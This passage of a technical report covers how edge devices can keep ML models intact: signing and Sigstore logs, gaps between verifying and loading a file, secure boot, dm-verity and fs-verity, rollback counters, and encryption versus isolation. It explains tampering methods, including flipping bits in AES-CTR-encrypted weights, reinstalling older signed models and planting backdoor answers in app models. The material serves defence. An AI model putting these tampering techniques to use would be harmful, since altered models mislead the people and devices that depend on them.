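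| Model and device | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, workstation processor | 332 MB/s, measured | 26 s |
| 784-128-10 network (407 KB), microcontroller, hashing in software | 1 MB/s, assumed | 0.41 s |
| 784-128-10 network, microcontroller with a hashing circuit | 20 MB/s, assumed | 0.02 s |
| GPT2-XL, embedded GPU | 5,000 MB/s, assumed | 1.7 s |

At 1 MB per second, hashing the small network takes as long as about 19 runs of the person detector described earlier. That delay is acceptable when a camera starts up, but not before every picture. For the large model, reading from storage may take longer than hashing. If the device reads from flash at 1,000 MB per second, loading GPT2-XL takes 8.6 seconds, and hashing each block on a GPU as it arrives would add very little time.

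Spoczynski and Melara claim larger gains but publish no timings to support them. They write that a GPU cuts the check of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. This is plausible, because copying the model to the GPU would take about three seconds at the 32 GB per second they give for the connection between processor and GPU. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require more than 1,000 GB per second. Even with the data already in GPU memory, only high-end GPUs approach that rate, so this claim should not guide plans for an embedded device.

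### Whether a valid signature means a good model

A company takes a risk if it skips its own tests on any model with a valid signature from a known developer. The developer may have signed the model without testing it, or someone else may have produced the signature.

A signature shows who approved a model file, but a developer can approve a bad model. An honest developer could have signed any of the networks whose backdoors appeared only after quantisation or compilation. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

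An insider can also tamper with a model before anyone signs it. Maruseac mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by altering a saved copy of the model, and Gan and Ghodsi cite sabotage by an intern at ByteDance. The Coalition for Secure AI wants signatures as early in training as possible because signing each copy as soon as it is saved would expose later changes to it, though this would not stop an insider who is authorized to sign.

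Signing test results as well as hashes would answer part of this objection. A testing laboratory could sign a statement that the model with a given hash scored 91 per cent on a named set of pictures, and the device's owner could require such a statement before installing the model. The owner would still have to trust the laboratory, and a model with a backdoor can still score well. But if a statement proved false, the signature would identify who made it, and owners could stop accepting that signer.

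Someone who steals a private key can sign any model, and devices will accept it as genuine. Sigstore reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a developer or an automated training job logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and has the signature entered in a public log. The log only allows additions, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. The model ships with a proof that its signature is in the log, which a device can check long after the certificate has expired.

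An intruder who takes over the developer's account can still obtain a certificate. The developer may then notice a signature in the log that nobody in the company made, so Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own names. The theft may otherwise go undetected, and even with monitoring, devices may install the intruder's model before the developer can send a warning.

The log also protects only devices that require a log entry. If a device accepts any signature that verifies against a fixed public key, someone who steals the matching private key can sign a model without logging it. Many small devices work this way because the check is simple and needs little code. Their manufacturers can keep the private key in security hardware that signs on request and never releases the key, but they also need a way to replace the public key on devices already sold. A separate problem is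 that an attacker can reinstall an older model with a genuine signature.

### The gap between check and use

A device may verify one file and then load another. Thistle's module passes the file's path to the verification program and then passes the same path to the framework, which opens the file again. An attacker with write access to the folder and good timing could replace the file between the two steps, and the framework would load an unchecked model. The module still stops models altered before verification, but it does not justify Thistle's statement that a device "never loads a tampered or unauthorized model".

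Spoczynski and Melara's published sample loader has the same gap, although closing such gaps is one of their aims. It reads the file, hashes the contents on the GPU, and then has PyTorch open the file again. The loader also marks the model as verified as soon as it has calculated a hash. It compares nothing unless the caller supplies the signers' keys, so without them it would accept any readable file.

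To ensure that the runtime uses the same bytes that were checked, the app can read the model file once into its own memory, verify that copy and give it to the runtime. Replacing the file in storage after the read then has no effect. ExecuTorch and TensorFlow Lite can both load a model from memory, but the device needs enough RAM for the whole model.

Larger devices often avoid the copy by mapping the file, so that the operating system reads parts of it into memory as the program needs them. Hashing a mapped file does not ensure that the program uses the bytes that were checked, because the system may drop a part from memory and later read it from storage again, including any changes made in the meantime. Shared libraries pose another problem because the dynamic loader normally expects a path and opens the file itself. The app can put a verified copy where no other program can write and load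 the library from there.

On a device with a GPU, the weights are copied to the GPU's memory after the main processor has checked them. Sentry hashes them once they are there, so it can detect changes made during the copy. But by then a loader has already read the unverified file, and a malformed file could have taken control of the loader. Sentry's hash also covers the weight arrays but not the code or configuration. A careful design would therefore verify the whole package before loading and hash the weights again on the GPU.

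Microcontrollers usually lack the RAM for a private copy of the weights, so they read them from flash at every inference, as the person detector's chip does. A successful check at startup therefore remains valid only while nobody can write to that flash.

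## Secure boot, verified storage and protection against old versions

The software that checks a model's signature needs checking too. Secure boot does this with a chain of checks that starts from a root of trust, which consists of code and a key that nobody can change after the device leaves the factory.

Each time the device starts, the fixed code verifies the first program in storage before running it. That program verifies the next one, and the chain continues at least as far as the operating system. The *Secure boot* documentation for Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source security layer for Arm microcontrollers, warns that if the first bootloader or the root key can be changed, an attacker may bypass the whole process and run any code.

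### Two boot chains compared

Jetson is NVIDIA's family of small Linux computers for robots and cameras. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the Jetson boot chain starts with the BootROM, code built into the chip. The device maker burns a hash of its public key into fuses, bits that software can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A fuse value of 1 (binary 001) can therefore become 3 (011) but not 4 (100).

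On microcontrollers, Trusted Firmware-M uses the open-source bootloader MCUboot by default. Trusted Firmware-M splits the device's software into a secure image, which handles keys and other sensitive work in isolation, and a non-secure image, which normally contains the application.

| Link | Jetson Orin | Microcontroller with Trusted Firmware-M |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | BootROM in the chip | First-stage bootloader in read-only memory or write-protected flash |
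| Root key | Hash of the maker's public key in fuses | Public key in write-once memory |
| First program to pass a check | Boot settings and early bootloaders | MCUboot |
| Operating system | UEFI, the firmware that starts Linux, verifies the kernel with its own set of keys | MCUboot verifies the secure and non-secure images, each with its own key |
| Runtime and model | No check unless the developer adds one | MCUboot's check covers them if they are in the non-secure image |

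A fixed root key can't be replaced if someone steals the matching private key. The newer Jetson Thor accepts up to 16 keys and lets the maker revoke the first 15. Its fuses hold one hash of the whole set, so the maker has to generate every key it may need before burning the fuses. Trusted Firmware-M's source code includes a sample private key for testing, and the documentation warns against using that key in products. If a maker shipped a device that trusted the sample key, anyone could sign firmware for that device.

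Bugs in boot code that cannot be changed also cannot be fixed. According to its release notes, MCUboot 2.5.0 validates images more strictly, but a device with an older MCUboot in write-protected flash cannot receive this improvement.

An attacker with physical access may be able to make the processor skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature. MCUboot's developers test for this in an emulator by damaging an image's signature, skipping instructions at one address after another, and recording whether the bad image starts. The project's design document, *Bootloader*, reports that code compiled without optimisation resists such faults better than optimised code, which is a problem on chips where developers optimise to save space.

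### Whether the chain reaches the model

On a microcontroller, the secure boot chain usually covers the model, because a model stored as a C array in the firmware is part of the non-secure image and is signed with it.

On a Jetson, the chain of verification can end before it reaches the model. According to NVIDIA, UEFI verifies the kernel, a description of the hardware, a small temporary filesystem used at start-up, a boot configuration file and the program that loads them. This list does not include the root filesystem, where Linux keeps its programs and a developer would normally install the runtime and the model. A Jetson that verifies every file on the list will therefore still start if the model there has been altered.

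Developers often store models separately from firmware so that they can update a model without updating the operating system. The model then sits on a writable partition that the boot chain does not verify. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) takes this approach even on a microcontroller. Its prototype uses secure boot for the platform and a separate signed statement for the model, because evidence about the platform does not establish the model's state.

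MCUboot can also keep the model separate from the firmware. It can manage several images, each with its own signature and pair of storage slots, so a developer could package the model as its own image. An image can also specify the minimum version of another image that it requires. If firmware 2.0 and model 2.0 each require at least version 2.0 of the other, MCUboot will not install one without the other. Because this requirement sets only a minimum, firmware 2.0 could still run with an incompatible model 3.0 unless that model required a later firmware version.

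### Verifying blocks as the device reads them

Linux has two tools that can extend the chain of trust to a model. Both use Merkle trees, so the kernel can check one block of storage without reading the rest.

The first, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only partition. When a program reads a block from storage, the kernel hashes it and follows a tree of hashes up to a root hash that it received at start-up. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* gives an example with 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes, or 128 MiB. One block can hold 128 hashes, so the tree needs 256 blocks for the hashes of the data, two for the hashes of those blocks, and one at the top. These 259 blocks add about 0.8 per cent to the partition.

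The dm-verity root hash must come from something the boot chain has already verified. On a Jetson, the developer could put it in the signed boot configuration file or the signed temporary filesystem. NVIDIA's June 2026 developer guide has chapters on disk encryption and rollback protection but none on dm-verity, so developers largely have to set this up themselves.

Because a dm-verity partition is read-only, changing one model means replacing the partition's contents and its root hash. fs-verity instead protects individual files on a writable filesystem, so it suits models that developers update separately. According to *fsverity.rst*, Debian's copy of the kernel documentation, enabling fs-verity on a file makes the filesystem build a hash tree for it and refuse all later writes to the file. The tree takes up about 1/127 of the file's size, or 68 MB for the 8,623 MB GPT2-XL. The device does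 most of the hashing when it installs the file and when it reads each part, which avoids one long wait at start-up.

fs-verity alone detects only accidental changes. Nobody can edit the protected file, but someone with access to the folder can delete it and put another in its place, complete with its own tree. The app therefore has to ask the kernel for the file's hash, which takes the same short time whatever the file's size, and check the developer's signature on it.

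This also closes the gap between check and use for models too large to copy into RAM. The app can open the file once, verify its hash, map that same open file into memory and pass the memory to the runtime. If the system drops part of the model from memory and later rereads it from storage, the kernel checks that part again. Neither tool rechecks data that stays in RAM, so neither detects a bit flip there.

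ArchWiki, a community guide to Arch Linux, warns that a user with full administrator rights can easily disable dm-verity on any partition except the root partition. A verified model partition on a running device therefore protects better against storage decay and against someone who removes the storage chip than against an intruder who already controls the system.

### When a flash block decays

MCUboot always verifies a new image before installing it, but checking the installed image at every start is optional. The check takes one to two seconds on a slow Cortex-M0 chip. Developers can configure MCUboot to save a successful result and skip later checks, but according to its documentation, an attacker could then replace the image after the first check.

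Suppose that a flash cell holding one of the person detector's weights decays while the camera is in use.

| Protection | When the device detects the damage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| MCUboot, check before installation only | Never | The detector runs with the wrong weight |
| MCUboot, check at every start | At the next restart | MCUboot refuses to start the device |
| dm-verity, default setting | When a program next reads the block from storage | The read fails, and other files still work |
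| dm-verity with error correction | When a program next reads the block from storage | The kernel repairs the block and verifies the result |
| fs-verity | When a program next reads the block from storage | The app gets an error, or a signal that normally ends it if it mapped the file |

A single wrong weight usually does little harm to a network, so refusing to start can be worse than the damage. The maker of a doorbell camera might reasonably prefer a slightly damaged detector to a dead device. But a failed check doesn't show whether a weight decayed or was tampered with, so a maker who ignores the failure accepts both. Error correction avoids this choice by repairing small amounts of damage. It needs extra storage and, according to the kernel documentation, must be combined with hashes so that the system never accepts a wrong repair.

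dm-verity can also restart the device when it finds a bad block. A restart may help if the error occurred while reading, but a permanently damaged block would cause one restart after another, so the developer has to add software that breaks the loop. Another option checks each data block only on the first read, which saves processor time and misses anything that changes in storage afterwards.

### Old models with genuine signatures

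Suppose release 1.5 of the camera's firmware contains a detector that misses people in red jackets, and release 1.6 corrects it. Release 1.5 still has a valid signature, so if an attacker reinstalls it, every check described so far will pass and the camera will run the flawed detector again.

To prevent this, the device can compare each release with a stored counter, as in the IETF's scheme of rising sequence numbers. In *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, Ban of Arm says that only trusted code may increase such a counter, nothing may decrease it, it must keep its value through power loss for the life of the device, and it must stop at its maximum instead of returning to zero.

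Ban recommends keeping this security counter separate from the version number and raising it only when a release fixes a security flaw. For example:

| Release | Change | Security counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | First release | 3 |
| 1.5 | New menu | 3 |
| 1.6 | Corrected detector | 4 |

A device on version 1.5 can return to 1.4 because their counters are equal, but a device on 1.6 cannot return to either. This protection works only if the developer treats the detector's blind spot as a security flaw. A team that raises the counter only for bugs in code would leave it at 3, and devices could still install the old model.

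Jetson boards use fuses as the counter. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes four 32-bit fuses for the Orin series, which allow 128 increases, enough for one a month for more than ten years. The fuses record the minimum version of only one component, a signed table of boot settings, which lists the minimum versions of the other components. In NVIDIA's example, the table requires version 3 of UEFI, so a device with version 1 installed stops during its next boot. Raising the fuse value is off by default, and the maker has to burn another fuse to enable it.

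The table has a fixed list of entries, which covers bootloaders, the trusted operating system and firmware for parts of the chip, but not the Linux kernel, the root filesystem or models. A Jetson that rejects an old bootloader can therefore still accept an old model. To prevent this, the maker has to either add a counter for models or build the lowest acceptable model version into the trusted operating system, which the table does protect.

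On a microcontroller, a model inside the firmware image gets the firmware's protection automatically. If the model has its own image, Ban advises giving it its own counter.

### Update manifests

An update manifest is a signed description of a release that specifies what a device should install and under what conditions. The manifest information model discussed earlier comes from the IETF's working group on Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT). Besides the rising sequence number, a manifest in this model lists the device type and, for each part of the release, its hash, where to store it and which other parts it needs.

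A sequence number cannot tell a device that something newer exists. An attacker who blocks the connection to the update server can keep a camera on release 1.5 indefinitely. The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software, addresses this with four signed files:

- The root file lists the keys that the device should trust for the other files.
- The targets file lists the available releases with their hashes.
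- The snapshot file gives the current version of the targets file, so nobody can combine lists from different dates.
- The timestamp file identifies the newest snapshot and expires after a short time, often a day or so.

If the attacker blocks the connection, the timestamp expires and the device can detect that its information is out of date. It still cannot get the new release, but it can raise an alarm. The server has to sign timestamps constantly, so the timestamp key stays online and is the easiest to steal. A thief with only that key can hide new releases but cannot approve a false model, because the keys for the root and targets files can stay offline.

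Expiry dates require a clock that the attacker cannot set back. Many microcontrollers lose the time when they lose power, so they would need to get it from a trusted source before relying on an expiry date.

### A failed update in a two-slot device

Protection against old versions conflicts with recovery, because a device that cannot run its new release needs the old one. MCUboot's swap mode keeps both releases, with the running one in the primary slot and the other in the secondary slot.

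Suppose the camera's firmware takes up 381 KiB, the size of the person detector and its code, in flash sectors of 4 KiB.

1. The camera is running release 1.5 with its counter at 3. It downloads release 1.6, which has counter value 4, into the secondary slot and requests a test.
2. At the next restart, MCUboot verifies the hash, signature and counter value of 1.6. If the download had been incomplete, MCUboot would erase it and start 1.5.
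3. MCUboot exchanges the two releases piece by piece and records each move in flash. The power fails when 40 of 96 sectors have changed places, so each slot holds a mixture that would fail a hash check. When power returns, MCUboot reads its records and finishes the exchange.
4. Release 1.6 starts and tests its detector on two stored pictures. Someone mixed up the label list during the build, so it reports "no person" for the picture with a person in it. The firmware does not confirm itself, and it restarts.
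5. MCUboot finds an unconfirmed release in the primary slot and exchanges the two again. The device's counter is still 3, so it accepts 1.5.

If the device had raised its counter to 4 as soon as 1.6 passed the signature check, it would have rejected 1.5 in step 5 and had nothing left to run. Ban therefore advises raising the counter only after the new release passes its health check. Until then the device still accepts the old release, so someone who can cut the power during every health check can keep the camera on the flawed detector.

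Suppose the maker then ships release 1.6.1 with the right labels. It passes the test, and the counter rises to 4. The copy of 1.5 in the secondary slot is now useless, and the camera has no fallback until the maker delivers another release with a counter value of at least 4.

The test in step 4 matters as much as the bootloader, because a test that only confirmed that the firmware had started would have permanently accepted the wrong labels. Trusted Firmware-M lets the developer decide whether to accept a release. If the application never confirms the release, MCUboot goes back to the old one at the next restart. MCUboot acts only at a restart, so recovering from a program that hangs also requires a watchdog, a timer that restarts the chip.

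Two slots double the flash for the firmware, from 381 to 762 KiB, and most of the increase is a second copy of the model. Swapping also wears out the flash. In the method that uses a separate scratch area, the number of updates is roughly

erase cycles ÷ (image size ÷ scratch size).

With 10,000 erase cycles and a 4 KiB scratch area, the camera could take about 105 updates, or two years of weekly ones. A 16 KiB area would raise this to about 420. MCUboot now also has a method that needs no scratch area and erases each slot once per swap.

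Jetson boards keep two complete sets of boot partitions, A and B, and can pair each with its own root filesystem. According to OE4T, a community project that builds Linux systems for Jetson, choosing a boot slot also selects the matching root filesystem. If an update fails and the board returns to the old slot, a model stored in the root filesystem reverts along with the runtime. But a model on a shared data partition stays at the new version, and the old runtime may load it. The maker can avoid this by keeping both versions of the model and having each system load its own.

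Recovery code needs testing too. In *UEFI A/B capsule update bootloop after power loss*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes cutting the power to a Jetson Orin during a bootloader update. The board correctly started from its good slot but entered an endless loop at the next ordinary restart. This is one report about one software version, but a test without a second restart would have missed the fault.

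### Legal duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, from baby monitors to apps. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. According to the European Commission's timeline, the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the Act as a whole will apply from 11 December 2027.

Annex I of the Act requires makers, based on an assessment of the product's risks, to protect stored data, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and to ensure that the product reports corruption. Makers must also be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, and must distribute those updates securely and, in most cases, free of charge. The support period is at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. These duties cover a packaged model because it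 consists of data and often code, even though the annex does not mention models.

The Act does not prescribe secure boot, dm-verity or version counters. Technical standards are supposed to give makers concrete ways to comply, but they are late. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports a proposed two-month delay to the standards due in 2026. Makers designing products for late 2027 have to choose their boot chain and fuses before some of the standards are ready.

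A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. These duties also cover products already on the market, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026).

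The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A backdoor in a shipped model would probably qualify, and an update system that lets attackers reinstall a flawed model probably would too. A detector that is merely inaccurate probably would not, so the Act may not require its maker to replace it.

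## Why encryption and isolation do not by themselves keep a model intact

Secure boot and verified storage work equally well whether or not the model is secret. Many vendors also encrypt the model or run it in an isolated part of the processor to keep competitors from copying its weights. Encryption alone does not reveal tampering, and isolation prevents only some kinds of it.

### Changing a weight without decrypting it

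AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles a 16-byte block of data under a secret key. In counter mode (AES-CTR), a device applies AES to a series of counter values rather than to the weights, producing a stream of unpredictable bits called the keystream. It then combines the keystream with the weights by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same keystream again restores the weights.

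The table shows what happens to an 8-bit weight of 3 if someone flips the top bit of its encrypted form.

| | Unaltered | One encrypted bit flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted byte | 10110110 | 00110110 |
| Keystream | 10110101 | 10110101 |
| Decrypted weight | 00000011 = 3 | 10000011 = −125 |

The same bit changes in the decrypted weight, and the device raises no error. In symbols, if the weight is P, the keystream is K and the attacker's change is D, then

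(P ⊕ K ⊕ D) ⊕ K = P ⊕ D.

The attacker can change a weight without knowing the key or the weight's current value. An attacker who does know the current value, perhaps because the vendor reused layers of a public network, can also choose the new one. For example, flipping the three bits in which 3 and 50 differ turns 3 into 50.

Counter mode also leaves every byte in its original position, so someone who knows the network's structure and the file format can work out where the biases and other high-precision values are. Flipping a few bits there can reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

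Some other modes give the attacker less control. In XTS, which is common in disk encryption, changing one encrypted bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block. Decryption still raises no error, and the four 32-bit weights in the block become random bit patterns. Each weight has an even chance of having its highest exponent bit set, which usually makes it enormous.

### Authentication tags and their cost

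Authenticated encryption adds a message authentication code, called a tag, to the encrypted data, and the device rejects the data if the tag does not match. AES-GCM, a common form, combines counter mode with a tag of up to 16 bytes. One tag for the whole file is enough for a model that fits in RAM, if the device checks the tag before using any weights.

An attacker who extracts a shared key can forge a tag, as with any message authentication code, so the vendor still needs to sign the model.

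Tags add more overhead when an accelerator, a processor specialised for neural networks, reads the weights from memory piece by piece during each inference. Each piece then needs a tag that the accelerator can check separately. *SeDA* (2025), a design for secure accelerators, describes computing each tag from the data, its address in memory and a version number. An attacker could otherwise swap two pieces along with their tags if the address were left out, or restore an old piece with its old tag if the version number were.

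The version numbers need protection too. Many designs protect them with a Merkle tree whose root stays on the chip, but the accelerator then has to read parts of the tree from memory as well as the tags.

The next table shows how piece size affects the overhead for a 46.8 MB ResNet-18 network, assuming 16-byte tags and no tree.

| Data per tag | Total size of tags | Extra data when reading the whole model | Data read to check an aligned 128-byte piece |
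|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 11.7 MB | 25% | 160 bytes |
| 512 bytes | 1.5 MB | 3.1% | 528 bytes |
| 4,096 bytes | 0.18 MB | 0.4% | 4,112 bytes |

Having each tag cover a large piece of data suits long continuous reads, but networks that often need only a few weights at a time do better with smaller pieces. *MGX* (2020) reports that general-purpose memory protection, including both encryption and tags, added 20 to 30 per cent overhead to an open-source accelerator. The overhead was higher when memory bandwidth was limited, as it often is on edge devices. *MGX* reduced it to almost nothing by using one tag for a large piece of data and generating version numbers on the chip. *GuardNN* (2020) similarly uses one tag for each 512-byte piece that its prototype accelerator writes.

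These savings are possible because an accelerator accesses memory in a predictable pattern. Weights are especially easy to handle because they do not change during inference, so one version number can cover the whole model.

### Tessera: fast decryption without integrity

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a way to keep weights secret on chips whose main processor and accelerator share memory. In a test on a Jetson AGX Xavier, Naskar recovered every byte of three networks' weights from that memory. The attack required administrator rights but no software flaw.

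Tessera would keep the weights encrypted in shared memory and place a decryption circuit between the memory and the accelerator. The decrypted weights would exist only briefly, in the accelerator's internal memory.

The design is fast because the circuit derives the counter from the memory address, so it can compute the keystream while it waits for the data. Once the data arrives, only the XOR remains. On the Xavier, computing the keystream for 64 bytes took 16.8 nanoseconds in software, and fetching data from memory took 43.2 nanoseconds. Naskar projects that Tessera would reach 98.4 per cent of the maximum memory bandwidth, but nobody has built the chip.

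Naskar calls the lack of integrity protection "a security-critical gap". If someone flips encrypted bits in memory, the accelerator receives altered weights and nothing detects the change. Naskar's examples involve physical access to the memory, but the design also assumes that an attacker may control the operating system. An operating system can normally write to shared memory, so the attacker could flip the bits using software alone.

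Moving encrypted weights to another address makes the circuit apply the wrong keystream and produce random numbers. The weights stay secret, but the accelerator would still run the network with those numbers.

As a remedy, Naskar sketches a tag for each 64-byte piece and a Merkle tree whose root stays in a secure part of the chip. A mismatch would stop the transfer before the weights reached the accelerator. Naskar leaves the full design and its timing to later work and considers this the most important gap to close before production.

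The 98.4 per cent projection would not hold with such tags. A 16-byte tag for every 64 bytes would leave at most 80 per cent of the bandwidth for weights, and reading the tree would reduce that further. The circuit can compute the keystream before the data arrives, but it cannot finish checking a tag until afterwards. Larger pieces would reduce the extra traffic, but Tessera uses 64-byte pieces because some layers need only 128 or 288 bytes at a time.

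Tags also would not stop someone from replacing the whole model. In Tessera, the developer encrypts the model's key and a hash of the app's certificate with the device's public key. Anyone who knows the public key and the certificate could package a different model with their own key, and tags made with that key would be valid. To prevent this, the device would have to require the developer's signature on the package.

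### What studies of mobile apps measured

Studies of Android apps suggest that many developers have not encrypted their models. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, assessed 120 models from popular apps in 2018 and classed 23 of them, or 19.2 per cent, as encrypted. That count included models in custom formats that their tools could not read, so the share with real encryption may have been lower.

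*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) found 1,468 apps with on-device models in US and Chinese app stores, and 41 per cent of these apps left their models unencrypted. Encryption was used by 26 per cent of the apps from Google Play and 66 per cent of those from the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. It often failed to keep the models secret, because an app has to decrypt its weights before using them. The researchers report extracting models from 66 per cent of the protected apps by searching memory while the apps ran.

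In *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2022) judged 520 models to be encrypted, mainly by testing whether their bytes looked random. They report this as 0.25 per cent of the models they collected, but 520 is 2.2 per cent of the 23,466 models they mention.

More recently, *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 403 Google Play apps and found 1,345 unencrypted TensorFlow Lite models and 21 encrypted ones (1.5 per cent of the total). The search used the usual file names, so it would have missed encrypted models with other names. The falling percentages do not establish a trend, because the four studies covered different stores and formats and defined encryption differently.

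The studies focused on theft because a stolen model has commercial value and because theft is easier to study than tampering. Sun and colleagues estimated that a leak could cost millions of dollars. Researchers can extract a model on their own phone, and they can often tell from the file alone whether it is encrypted. To learn whether an app would detect an altered model, they have to alter the model and run the app. They also can't find a model that someone altered on a particular user's phone by collecting apps from a store. In their survey of AI on phones, Huang and colleagues write that model stealing has received extensive attention, while attacks that directly change weights have only recently emerged.

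*THEMIS* provides some evidence about alteration, although it was designed to help owners identify stolen models. The researchers changed the weights so that each model gave a planted answer to a particular input pattern, then rebuilt the apps with the altered models. Of the 403 apps, 327 (81 per cent) kept working and gave the planted answer. These included two apps with encrypted models, one that recognises skin cancer and one that warns visually impaired people of obstacles. Some of the other apps resisted the alteration by detecting the rebuild.

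The result suggests that few apps check their own models effectively, but it does not show that an attacker could alter a model on someone else's phone. Rebuilding an app invalidates the developer's signature, and Android would not accept the rebuilt app as an update to the original.

### What TrustZone isolates

A trusted execution environment can prevent changes that a tag would only detect. TrustZone divides a processor's work between a Normal World, which runs Android or Linux and ordinary apps, and a Secure World, which has its own small operating system and protected memory. If software in the Secure World copies a model into that memory, then verifies its signature and runs it there, an attacker who controls Android cannot alter the model after the check.

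Large models rarely fit in secure memory, however. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts its typical size at 10 to 32 MB, too little for the 46.8 MB ResNet-18. The Secure World also usually cannot access the accelerator. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) reports that running a whole network inside a trusted execution environment can make inference up to 50 times slower.

A manufacturer can reserve more secure memory, but other software then loses it permanently. In Naskar's example, reserving 2 GB on an 8 GB phone leaves 6 GB for everything else. *TZ-LLM* (2025) expands secure memory for language models when needed instead of reserving a fixed amount, and it lets the secure and normal worlds take turns using the accelerator.

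Microcontrollers have much less room. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), which presents VECODI, puts their secure RAM at tens of kilobytes. The person detector needs 98 KiB of working memory, even with its weights in flash.

### Running only part of a network inside

Some designs run only the most sensitive part of a network in the Secure World. DarkneTZ, reviewed by Moon and colleagues, protects the last layers because they reveal the most about the training data, and runs the earlier layers outside without protection. ShadowNet disguises the layers that consist mainly of multiplication, sends them to the accelerator, and computes the rest in the Secure World.

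These designs aim to make models harder to copy, and that goal is a poor guide to which layers need integrity protection. An error in an early layer affects every later one. If someone alters a weight outside the Secure World, the protected layers will receive incorrect inputs, even if they compute correctly. Disguising the weights does not solve this, because the Secure World may remove the disguise from a wrong result without detecting the error.

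The trusted part can check the results it receives. Slalom, an earlier design, does this for layers that multiply a table of weights W by a list of inputs x to get outputs y. Before inference, the trusted part chooses a list of secret random numbers r and computes s = rW from the correct weights. It can then test whether

s · x = r · y,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose the rows of W are (2, 1) and (3, 5), and x is (4, 6). The correct output is then (14, 42). If r is (3, 2), s is (12, 13), and both sides of the test equal 126. If a bit flip changes the weight 5 to 1, the output becomes (14, 18) and the right side falls to 78, which reveals the error. Real systems choose r from a much larger range, so that a wrong result is very unlikely to pass.

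This test takes much less work than repeating the layer's calculation for many inputs. However, the device still has to move data between the trusted and untrusted parts at every such layer, which slows inference.

### ASGARD: a whole model in a virtual machine

ASGARD protects the whole model in a virtual machine, a software environment with its own operating system and memory. A hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, separates it from Android. Moon and colleagues built ASGARD on a commercially available Arm chip with an accelerator. It works as follows:

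1. Secure boot verifies the hypervisor.
2. The virtual machine starts only if the model's provider has signed its software.
3. The virtual machine proves its identity to the provider and receives the model over an encrypted connection. It later stores an encrypted copy for its own use.
4. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine sole use of the accelerator and stops other hardware from accessing its memory.
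5. Apps send inputs to the virtual machine and receive only the final answer. The hypervisor resets the accelerator before anyone else uses it.

In the main comparison, MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, took 2.01 per cent longer to run under ASGARD than without protection. A simulated version of ShadowNet took more than four times as long as ASGARD.

Most of the potential slowdown comes from switching between the virtual machine and Android, which happens when the accelerator reaches an operation it does not support and has to interrupt the main processor. ASGARD groups such operations where it can. The table shows the effect on six networks, measured separately from the main comparison.

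| Network | Switches before and after grouping | Added time before grouping | Added time after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1, 1 | 1.39% | No change |
| InceptionV3 | 10, 10 | 2.62% | No change |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13, 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18, 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26, 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38, 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

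One network ran slightly faster with protection than without it. An unprotected program could probably benefit from grouping too, so this result does not show that isolation saves time.

Moon and colleagues designed ASGARD to prevent model theft, but its barriers also stop a compromised Android system from writing to the model's memory. The compromised system can still affect the output. It handles the accelerator's interrupts, and a false interrupt could make the virtual machine continue before a calculation has finished. Moon and colleagues suggest that the hypervisor check that interrupts are genuine. Android also supplies the inputs and receives the answers, so a compromised system could change "person" to "no person" without touching the model.

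An attacker might also restore an older copy of the model. The key for the stored model stays the same when the virtual machine restarts, so the older copy may still open unless the software checks its version.

ASGARD does not protect against physical tampering with the accelerator or its connections. Separating memory in software does not stop Rowhammer either. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture can encrypt a virtual machine's memory, but detecting changes to that memory would still require an integrity check such as tags.

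### The cost of trusting an inference engine

Isolation protects a model from software outside the trusted part, but every program inside it has to be trustworthy. ASGARD adds about 2,000 lines of code to a hypervisor of 12,000, but the virtual machine's software is much larger. Moon and colleagues cut it from 28.0 to 17.4 MB by removing unused features. By comparison, two older phones they cite had secure operating systems of only 0.21 and 1.5 MB.

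Part of the reduction came from relaxing the separation between the inference program and the operating system inside the virtual machine. Moon and colleagues argue that this separation does little to keep the model secret because the inference program can already read it. But relaxing the separation also means that a serious bug in the program could give an attacker control of the whole virtual machine. The bugs Trail of Bits found in ExecuTorch show that such a bug is a realistic concern. Getting the model from an authenticated provider reduces the risk of a malicious file, but the inputs still come from Android.

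Where the inference engine runs determines how far such an attack could spread. Privileged software in TrustZone's Secure World can access all of the Normal World's memory, so a bug there could put the entire phone at risk. In ASGARD, the hypervisor would still confine the attacker to one virtual machine. That is a strong reason to run a large inference engine in a virtual machine, even though the virtual machine's software is bigger.

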